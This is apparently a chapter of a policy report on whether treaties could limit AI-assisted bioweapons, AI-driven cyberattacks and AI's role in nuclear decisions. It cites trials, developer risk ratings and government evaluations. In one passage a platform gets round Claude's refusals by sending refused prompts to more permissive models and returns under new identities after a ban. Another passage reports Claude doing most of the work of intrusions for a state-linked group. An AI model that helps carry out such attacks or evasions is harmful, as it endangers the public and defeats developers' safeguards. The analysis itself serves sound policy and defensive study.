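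A model can't handle equipment or obtain ingredients, though, and people learn much laboratory skill by practice and by watching others. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people who work on biological risk often bring up Aum Shinrikyo. This Japanese cult killed 13 people on Tokyo trains in 1995 with sarin, a nerve gas. It had also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having plenty of money and trained scientists.

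Specialised biological design tools pose a different problem, because they could one day produce pathogens or toxins more dangerous than any in nature. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. For now, these tools mostly help people who already have a good laboratory, because someone still has to make each design and test whether it works.

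### A trial with 153 beginners

The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now outscore virologists with doctorates on questions about lab procedure. Those scores don't show whether a beginner using the same system would succeed at actual lab work, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

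In a trial between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to a group that had only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless laboratory virus as the product. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

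Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). A gap that small could easily arise by chance. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and they finished that task about six days sooner. More of the AI group's members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

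After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They also estimated an 85.5 percent chance that AI helped at all, but an analysis chosen after the results are known deserves less trust than one planned in advance.

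The trial was also too small, given how few participants succeeded. Its planners had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The main result therefore rules out a dramatic effect of 2025 models on beginners, but there could still be a smaller effect that is large enough to be worrying.

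Any forecast of how much future models will help beginners depends on why these models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, which suggests that beginners needed to see the work done. But SecureBio and RAND researchers later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Better text won't replace practice in the lab, but developers do reduce errors with each new generation of models.

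The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and the organisers had split the work into separate, simplified tasks. A terrorist would have to find the materials and put the whole process together. But the participants had only eight weeks and four hours' training in using AI, and their models date from mid-2025, though these ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026.

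### What developers have found since

The public has to rely largely on developers' own tests of newer models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The first, CB-1, covers assistance with making known weapons. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the extremely specialised experts that even a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon.

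In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 abilities but judged that it had not reached CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it also treated its next large model, Opus 5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. In September it released Sonnet 5.5, which it again treated as CB-1, with the same biological protections as Opus 5.

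A company that judges its own product has a commercial reason to find it safe enough to sell, so Anthropic's admission of doubt carries some weight. The evidence is harder for outsiders to assess. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent critique of a later verdict that CB-2 had not been reached, describes a heavy reliance on tests that take many hours of human work. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the threshold more recent than one from May.

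Cases of actual misuse mostly involve trained people. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted five attempts to use Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they meant harm. In a case involving bird flu, Anthropic's filters had kept the researcher on weaker models, which the company estimated gave only limited help.

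According to the Irish Times, a University of Cambridge study found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases to design explosive devices. No known biological attack has depended on AI, but the political scientist James Fearon ranks the threat of such an attack above great-power war. The 2026 evidence supports concern about skilled groups, but how much AI would help beginners is still a guess.

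### Governments as go-betweens

This threat suits a treaty well in one respect, which is that states have much less reason to cheat than they would under a ban on a weapon they wanted for themselves. Almost every government would lose if a terrorist released a contagious disease, since it might spread to that government's own people.

The difficulty is getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders, because a buyer can look for one that doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of suppliers screen and that screening catches 95 percent of dangerous orders. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would be caught about 86 percent of the time, but one who sought out a supplier that doesn't screen would never be caught. One country that carelessly lets its suppliers skip screening can therefore undo much of what the others achieve.

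Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention already requires each party to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory, by private persons as well as officials. But the convention has no inspectors, which helped the Soviet Union break it for two decades. Inspectors would be more useful against a state program like that than against a small group, because they would visit known institutes and factories and have no reason to look in a rented room. Stopping small groups depends more on whether each party has good laws and enforces them.

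Talks on a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) broke down in 2001, and in 2022 governments set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, records that members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft text by the end of their August 2026 meeting. But the group decides by consensus, and agreement on individual paragraphs does not bind members if they reject the whole text. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned language about legally binding verification.

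Even if all the parties agreed to the draft, it wouldn't create an inspectorate, because it only sets out what a further group would discuss about verification. The draft would create a scientific body that reports to the parties every year, which could at least keep them up to date on AI. According to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026), the working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December, and a review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding".

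Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, deals with non-state groups more directly. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every member state, including those outside the convention. States may not support any non-state actor that tries to make or obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts and control related materials, which include equipment and technology.

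These duties come close to what a treaty on AI-assisted bioweapons would need, but they are vague. Governments must have "appropriate effective" laws, and largely decide for themselves what that means. A committee collects their reports and helps them find assistance, but it has no inspectors and doesn't impose penalties. Many states still lack some of the laws the resolution requires. The resolution also predates modern AI, so it doesn't mention DNA orders or model weights. The Council could add them without negotiating a new treaty, provided that none of its five permanent members vetoed the change.

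### A duty to screen DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Writing from inside the industry, Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a careful supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the supplier looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This screening is expensive and sometimes means turning business away, so a supplier that skips it may win the order. Many suppliers therefore want governments to require all of them to screen orders. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists in asking the US Congress to make screening mandatory.

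The White House introduced a partial screening requirement for synthetic DNA on 5 November, described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders above a minimum length, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

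The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, the buyers a terrorist would most resemble. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays interviews from the journal *Science*, describes other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that buyers could spread their orders over several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points to the many benchtop machines already in use, and to ways of altering organisms that require no synthetic DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to write the standards and test the suppliers, has no guaranteed money to do so.

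Screening software also has to recognise unfamiliar dangers. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants, then ran these through the screening programs that suppliers use. The programs missed many of them. After the developers updated their software, it caught on average about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to still work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. The experiment does show that defenders can fix a weakness quickly if they find it before attackers do, and that they will have to keep looking for new ones.

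Modern biotechnology falls in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control, but a treaty requiring suppliers to screen orders wouldn't require anyone to inspect laboratories. An international body could check whether suppliers stop dangerous orders by placing test orders, much as NIST plans to do in the United States. These tests would reveal almost nothing about any country's armed forces.

Much of this screening may be achievable without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules, and that American market requirements could lead foreign suppliers to screen as well. Those requirements should work on companies that sell to Americans. A treaty could help with suppliers that serve only their home region, which the requirements wouldn't reach. *Developing a Common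 Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists cost among the main barriers and introduces shared software to lower it. An agreement that paid for such tools in poorer countries would probably achieve more than one that only required them.

### Guarding weights and restricting open releases

A treaty could also require governments to make AI companies protect their model weights from theft. In 2024, RAND researchers proposed five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, and a treaty could adopt this scale. Governments have good reason to protect their own companies' models but less reason to stop their spies from stealing other countries' models. They would also be very unlikely to show a rival's inspectors where their defences are weak. States might accept a common standard that each enforces at home, with little outside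 checking.

Theft of a closed model matters less if someone soon releases an equally capable one openly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, if a closed model showed a dangerous biological ability in January, anyone might be able to download a comparable one in May. The lag is an average for general ability and could be longer or shorter in biology. Governments move much more slowly. The American screening policy, which covers only one country, takes 340 days to come fully into force, nearly three times the estimated lag.

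Detecting a breach is of little use here. If a developer openly releases a forbidden model, other governments will know within hours, but by then people all over the world will have copies. When a state breaks a treaty by building missiles, other states can demand that it dismantle them. After an open release, the offending state could delete every copy it owned, and a terrorist who had already downloaded the model would still have it. Governments cannot inspect or bargain with owners they cannot identify. An agreement between states can therefore control a technology only while no one but states or a few companies has it.

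The rule would therefore have to apply before release. States could agree that developers must test every highly capable model for biological dangers and must not publish the weights of any model that crosses a set threshold. For now, this would cover few enough companies to be practical, but the number will grow as models of any given ability become cheaper to build. The rule would be hardest on countries whose developers compete by giving their models away, above all China, and on poorer countries that depend on free models.

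Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data is a partial alternative to banning open release. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a model trained on filtered data resisted considerable later training meant to restore the missing knowledge. It could still use such material when a user supplied it. A duty to filter would burden developers less than a ban, so states may find it easier to accept. Neither measure would indefinitely hold back people who can train models themselves, but both would allow time to strengthen the other defences.

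### Defences that need no cooperation from the attacker

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, by RAND (2026), proposes nine layered safeguards, on the view that no single one is enough. They include restricted access to sensitive AI tools, early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to an outbreak. Blocking access to materials and information may stop a lone amateur. Well-funded groups can work around such barriers, so RAND emphasizes detection and the risk of being caught more heavily against them. Several of the nine safeguards would be much less effective if the United States acted alone.

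The big AI developers already filter dangerous questions, vet users who want access to advanced biological abilities and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. In one of Anthropic's own cases, its filter blocked a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily, but the request had come through another company's platform, which sent prompts to more permissive models when Claude refused them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator came back under new identities. One company's safeguards protect much better if its competitors have them too, which is an argument for making them a legal duty for all developers. No one has published a measurement of how much these safeguards reduce the chance of an attack. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, might supply better evidence.

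The same defences apply to a spreading disease whether or not AI helped to make it. Laboratories that routinely sequence samples from hospitals and sewage can detect an unfamiliar pathogen early, although nobody has tested such a system against a deliberate attack. Respirator masks work before anyone has identified the disease, if hospitals have enough in stock. Vaccines have the best-documented effect. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that covid vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year of use. But the first covid vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and a vaccine against a pathogen built to evade immunity might take longer. Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness alongside DNA screening.

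States could agree on this kind of defence more easily than on restrictions, and they have begun to. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed its central bargain, under which countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, tests and medicines in return. Countries can't sign the agreement until they settle the terms of this exchange. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports that nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not settled them, and that negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027.

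## Can a treaty limit cyberattacks carried out with AI?

Most large powers routinely break into other countries' computers, whereas hardly any government wants an epidemic. A treaty on cyberattacks would therefore ask states to give up something they already use and that AI is making more valuable to them.

### What AI systems can do

The best public measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. The institute estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model was the first to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on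 average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The new Mythos also became the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the trend on a separate set of shorter tasks. Researchers estimated how long each task would take a human expert, then worked out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 their estimate was 4.7 months. At that rate the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.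 But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the new models completed nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure the models' limits.

The simulated networks are easy targets because nobody defends them and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them.

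In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. China rejected the accusation. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude's reports to the attackers sometimes included passwords that didn't work. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for them to check the account.

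On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level on its own scale, and said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. In the version of the scale OpenAI published in 2025, this level applies only to models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The rating is OpenAI's judgement of what its model could do, and no one has seen such an attack on a country.

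Less capable tools are already in wide use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the FBI warned in November that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. ARTEX is a freely available program that lets a language model run intrusions. The attackers' targets included banks, hospitals, energy companies and governments.

### What a "splendid first cyber strike" would need

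The worst case is what Mitre called a "splendid first cyber strike", the cyber version of his "wonder weapon". The phrase comes from Cold War strategists, who called a nuclear first strike "splendid" if it would leave the enemy unable to retaliate.

AI has become better at finding flaws, but a strike like this would also require access to the target's networks. Many military networks are not connected to the internet, and the institute's simulations gave the model its initial access. Patient states have gained such access without AI. The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached an isolated Iranian enrichment plant and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. AI could let a state get into far more networks at once.

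The attacker would then need everything to work on the same day. It can lose access whenever the victim updates software, replaces machines or discovers the intruder, and it can't rehearse on the enemy's real systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike must disable 20 separate systems and has a 95 percent chance of disabling each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of disabling all 20 is only 36 percent. At 99 percent each, it rises to 82 percent, but an 18 percent chance of failure is still a serious risk if one surviving system can launch nuclear weapons. Systems that share software would tend to fail or survive together, so a single flaw could make the odds better or worse than this.

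The effects of cyberattacks have also tended to wear off quickly. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within six hours. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's invasion, an attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian army relied on. The attack caused real confusion, but Ukraine kept fighting. An attacker who destroyed equipment could do more lasting harm, because large power transformers can take years to replace.

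Finally, the victim could retaliate with missiles instead of a cyberattack, and a nuclear power with submarines at sea could launch nuclear missiles from them. A cyber strike would be decisive only if it also paralysed the victim's nuclear forces, and the attacker could hardly be sure of that beforehand. Nothing observed so far suggests that better hacking alone would be enough to do this. A cyber strike could more plausibly slow an enemy's mobilisation for a few days at the start of a conventional war, which could matter a great deal in a fight over an island such as Taiwan.

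### Why a ban on cyber weapons would be hard to check

Cyber weapons fall in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", and AI makes it even harder to tell military technology from civilian. A model that can find software flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an attacker, so a ban on that ability would take it away from defenders too.

Outsiders can't see whether a state has cyber weapons, because a weapon may be a small file, or just the knowledge that a certain program has a certain flaw. To count such weapons, inspectors would have to search the computers of armies and intelligence services. A missile still works after an inspection, but a state can't prove what cyber weapons it holds without giving them up, because once inspectors have seen how an attack works, their own country can repair the flaw it uses.

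States also tolerate espionage, and few would sign a treaty that outlawed it. But a spy who has enough access to a computer to read messages can often use the same access to delete them or shut the computer down. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

It may not know who sent the intruder, either. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the Ukrainian blackout, almost five years after it happened. Attribution can be faster when intelligence agencies are already watching. In February 2022 American and British officials took three days to blame Russia for an attack on Ukrainian banks. But SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the US government was still investigating a breach of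 the Air Force's cloud platform. CBS News' *U.S. Air Force cloud platform breached by hackers, report says* adds that operators had found the breach during system upgrades. If thousands of AI agents used widely available tools, investigators would have fewer of the human habits that help identify a hacking group.

### What earlier promises achieved

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms at the United Nations. One is that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms on 23 December 2015, the day of the Ukrainian blackout. A year later hackers cut power in Kyiv. The norms have given governments an agreed standard to cite when they accuse someone, but it's hard to find an attack they prevented.

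A narrower promise worked better for a while. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The agreement didn't restrict ordinary spying. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions it traced to Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The agreement can't explain the whole decline, which began in 2014, after the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. Xi's reorganisation of the army and American threats of sanctions in the weeks before the deal may also have contributed.

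The restraint didn't last. By late 2018 American officials were saying openly that China had broken the agreement, and in December they charged two hackers whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to lose by returning to theft. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington now believes its cyber agreements with Beijing from those years put American companies at a disadvantage. Still, a few years of less theft were worth having, and no other promise between rivals about cyber operations has been followed by such a measurable drop.

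Joe Biden tried a similar approach with Russia in June 2021, after a Russian-speaking gang had shut down a major American fuel pipeline. He gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits. Within weeks, another gang attacked hundreds of businesses through a software supplier, but Russia arrested 14 of its alleged members in January 2022. The invasion of Ukraine ended this cooperation a month later.

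The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is binding, but it deals with criminals and doesn't restrict what a state's own hackers may do. That is probably one reason so many governments could accept it. More than 70 states have signed it, and it takes effect after 40 have ratified it. Countries that join must outlaw hacking and help one another collect electronic evidence. Human rights groups object that repressive governments could use it to pursue critics abroad.

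In these cases, states kept their promises best when the forbidden act was narrow, victims could see it in their own networks, and someone was ready to punish it. Each of these conditions matters more than whether the promise is in a treaty. A pledge not to build AI-assisted cyber weapons would meet none of these conditions.

### What an agreement could still do

States could agree not to attack certain targets. Hospitals would be the easiest to agree on, because a government gains little by attacking them and looks terrible when others find out. Most attacks on hospitals come from criminals seeking ransom, so such an agreement would help most by requiring each state to arrest those who operate from its territory. Russia's brief cooperation suggests that governments can make these arrests when they want to. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also worked on a digital version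 of its emblem, which would mark medical systems as protected. An AI agent could check for the mark automatically, although criminals might use the mark to find victims.

Nuclear command systems are harder to protect by treaty, because each side would like to know what the other's commanders are saying. A ban on sabotage alone would be nearly useless, since a victim that finds an intruder in its systems can't tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to sabotage. The treaty would have to forbid any intrusion. Each state would lose some intelligence but could be more confident that its forces would work, and a victim wouldn't have to prove an intruder's intent. No outsider could verify compliance. The main deterrent would be the chance that the victim catches the intruder, and better AI tools for searching one's own networks might raise that chance.

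Governments could also warn each other. The United States and Russia set up a line for cyber incidents in 2013, and Obama used it in 2016 to complain about interference in the American election. Since 2024 a UN directory has listed officials whom other governments can contact in an emergency. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could serve the same purpose. A denial over such a line proves little, but the other side can test a quick warning that a worm has escaped, with details of how to stop it.

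Sharing newly discovered flaws would be even more useful, but spies have an interest in keeping them secret. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. The United States has an official procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use. Neither country is likely to share its most valuable discoveries with the other. But they might agree to report flaws in software that runs hospitals, or in equipment so common that an attack on it would badly hurt both countries.

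### Does AI favour attack or defence?

People who expect AI to help attackers more than defenders point out that an attacker may need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. Software updates can also help attackers. Google's threat researchers warned in November 2026 that hackers now use AI to study each update, work out which flaw it fixes and build an attack on everyone who hasn't installed it. Most users used to have at least a few days to install an update before such attacks began, and automation shortens that time. Many hospitals and water companies also run old systems that they cannot easily update.

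The opposing argument is that a software company can run the same model on its own source code before selling the product, and protect millions of users with one repair. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which ended in August 2025, automated systems found most of the flaws the organisers planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. Google said in July 2025 that its AI agent had found a flaw in a common database program just as criminals were preparing to exploit it.

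Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, suggest how both sides could be right. More investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a program has 100 serious flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any particular flaw with the same probability x, independently of each other. If defenders repair a share f of what they find, attackers can still use

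100 × x × (1 − f × x)

of the flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (x) | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and then help defenders. If defenders repair only half of the flaws they find, better tools keep helping attackers. The illustration leaves out new flaws that programmers add, and a determined attacker may need only one remaining flaw. But it suggests that the dispute is largely about how fast defenders can make repairs, which an AI model's hacking score doesn't measure.

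Repairs now seem to be the bottleneck. Arun Sundararajan, an economist of technology at New York University, says in WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* that the ability to detect vulnerabilities has improved dramatically, but the ability to fix them has not improved as much. For the next few years, attackers will probably have the advantage against old and poorly maintained systems, while large software companies may soon be safer than before.

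### A head start for defenders

AI developers can improve those odds by giving defenders a new model first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also started Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and companies. OpenAI's limits on Astra follow a similar idea. The head start can't last long if open-weight models catch up in about four months, and it does little for an organisation that can't install fixes in that time.

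The developer also has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank can get access to the model and has staff who can use it, but a small water utility has neither the access nor the staff. Foreign governments may suspect that an American company has also shared its model with American spies. A treaty could help by setting rules for early access so that, for example, a Chinese hospital supplier received repairs at the same time as an American one. Sharing the repairs would be much easier to agree on than sharing the model.

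### Faster patching and the outages of November 2026

Rushed repairs carry their own risk, and many people believed they were seeing it in November 2026. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on television that AI might be behind them. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) notes that he got the theory from one unnamed industry contact and that his own department's cybersecurity agency considered the incidents unrelated.

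No official finding attributes any of these outages to AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress that they were separate failures connected with maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Microsoft a hidden defect and Apple an internal update.

The worst of them stopped nearly all departing flights for about five hours on 13 November. It disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. Officials at first thought that repairs for flaws found by AI might have contributed, tv3.lt's *Įsilaužta į JAV karinių oro pajėgų debesų kompiuterijos sistemą* reports. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a different account on 1 December, according to Texas Public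 Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Bedford said a contractor's technician in Arkansas was connecting a new router to a fibre-optic line without knowing the line was faulty. When the technician forced the change through, a flood of signals spread across the network. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes this as a preliminary analysis. The contractor blames incompatible routers, and the manufacturer says its device worked as configured.

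The evidence that AI played an indirect role is stronger for the NSA outage. The agency cited scheduled maintenance, but sources told CBS News that the outage followed urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language behind most websites. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, says AI now finds flaws so fast that organisations try to repair too many at once. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report in which a congressional official made the same point, though the headline claims much more than the official did. Warner's explanation is plausible for some of the outages, but it fits Bedford's account of the flight stoppage poorly, because that technician was replacing old copper wiring.

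Organisations can reduce the risk of a repair breaking a system by testing it on a copy, installing it in stages and keeping a quick way back to the old version. All three take time, which an attacker with an AI model can use to exploit the unrepaired flaw. Governments would do better to pay for test systems and spare equipment beforehand than to order everyone to install repairs faster.

Where an operator can't repair a system quickly, it can disconnect it. Iranian hackers' operations have usually had small effects, against "poorly secured industrial control devices", according to Mullin's written testimony, as quoted in andmagazine's *Part 1*. Many such devices don't need to be reachable from the internet. In October unidentified hackers took remote control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires. They could not have done this if the refrigerators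 had been offline. Stuxnet showed that isolated systems can still be attacked, and operators who disconnect their systems lose the convenience of remote maintenance. Ukraine's engineers restored the power in 2015 largely because their old grid still had switches that people could work by hand, so utilities that modernise would be wise to keep some manual switches.

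## Can a treaty keep AI from making nuclear war more likely?

AI could make nuclear war more likely in two ways. It could distort the warnings and advice leaders receive in a crisis, causing them to launch nuclear weapons by mistake. It could also help one side find or disable the weapons its rival would retaliate with, or convince either side that this had become possible. The United States and China have made promises about human control of nuclear weapons, but they have no agreement on using AI to find each other's forces.

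### Software between the sensor and the president

A leader would first learn of a nuclear attack from sensor data. Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, radars track the missiles once they come over the horizon, and officers judge whether the signals show a real attack. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less, so an American president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond.

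Computers in this chain have already raised false alarms. In November 1979 someone loaded a training exercise into the American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles and reported the alarm as false.

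AI could help here, because software that compares sensor readings faster would leave people more time to think. But there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks on a country with modern sensors, so developers have to train the software on simulations. And because attacks are so rare, even an accurate system's alarms could be mostly false. Suppose that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and that a system catches every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days it would give one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so an officer who sees an alarm should put the chance of a real attack at about 1 percent. The officer may trust the alarm much more than that, because the system is right on 99.9 percent of days, and may be especially likely to do so with only ten minutes left to decide.

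People under time pressure also tend to trust machines. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft that the system had wrongly identified as threats. The crews could have overruled the system but had only seconds to do so.

Language models can influence nuclear decisions less visibly, because staff may use them to summarise intelligence or draft the options a leader chooses from. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control nuclear use. A leader could technically keep that promise while choosing from options that a model had drafted.

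### What language models recommend in a nuclear crisis

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran the largest test so far of what such advice might look like. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the country and wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times by picking from a fixed list, which gave about 380,000 answers.

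In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a fault, since some states do threaten early use.

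The inconsistency is more worrying. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite.

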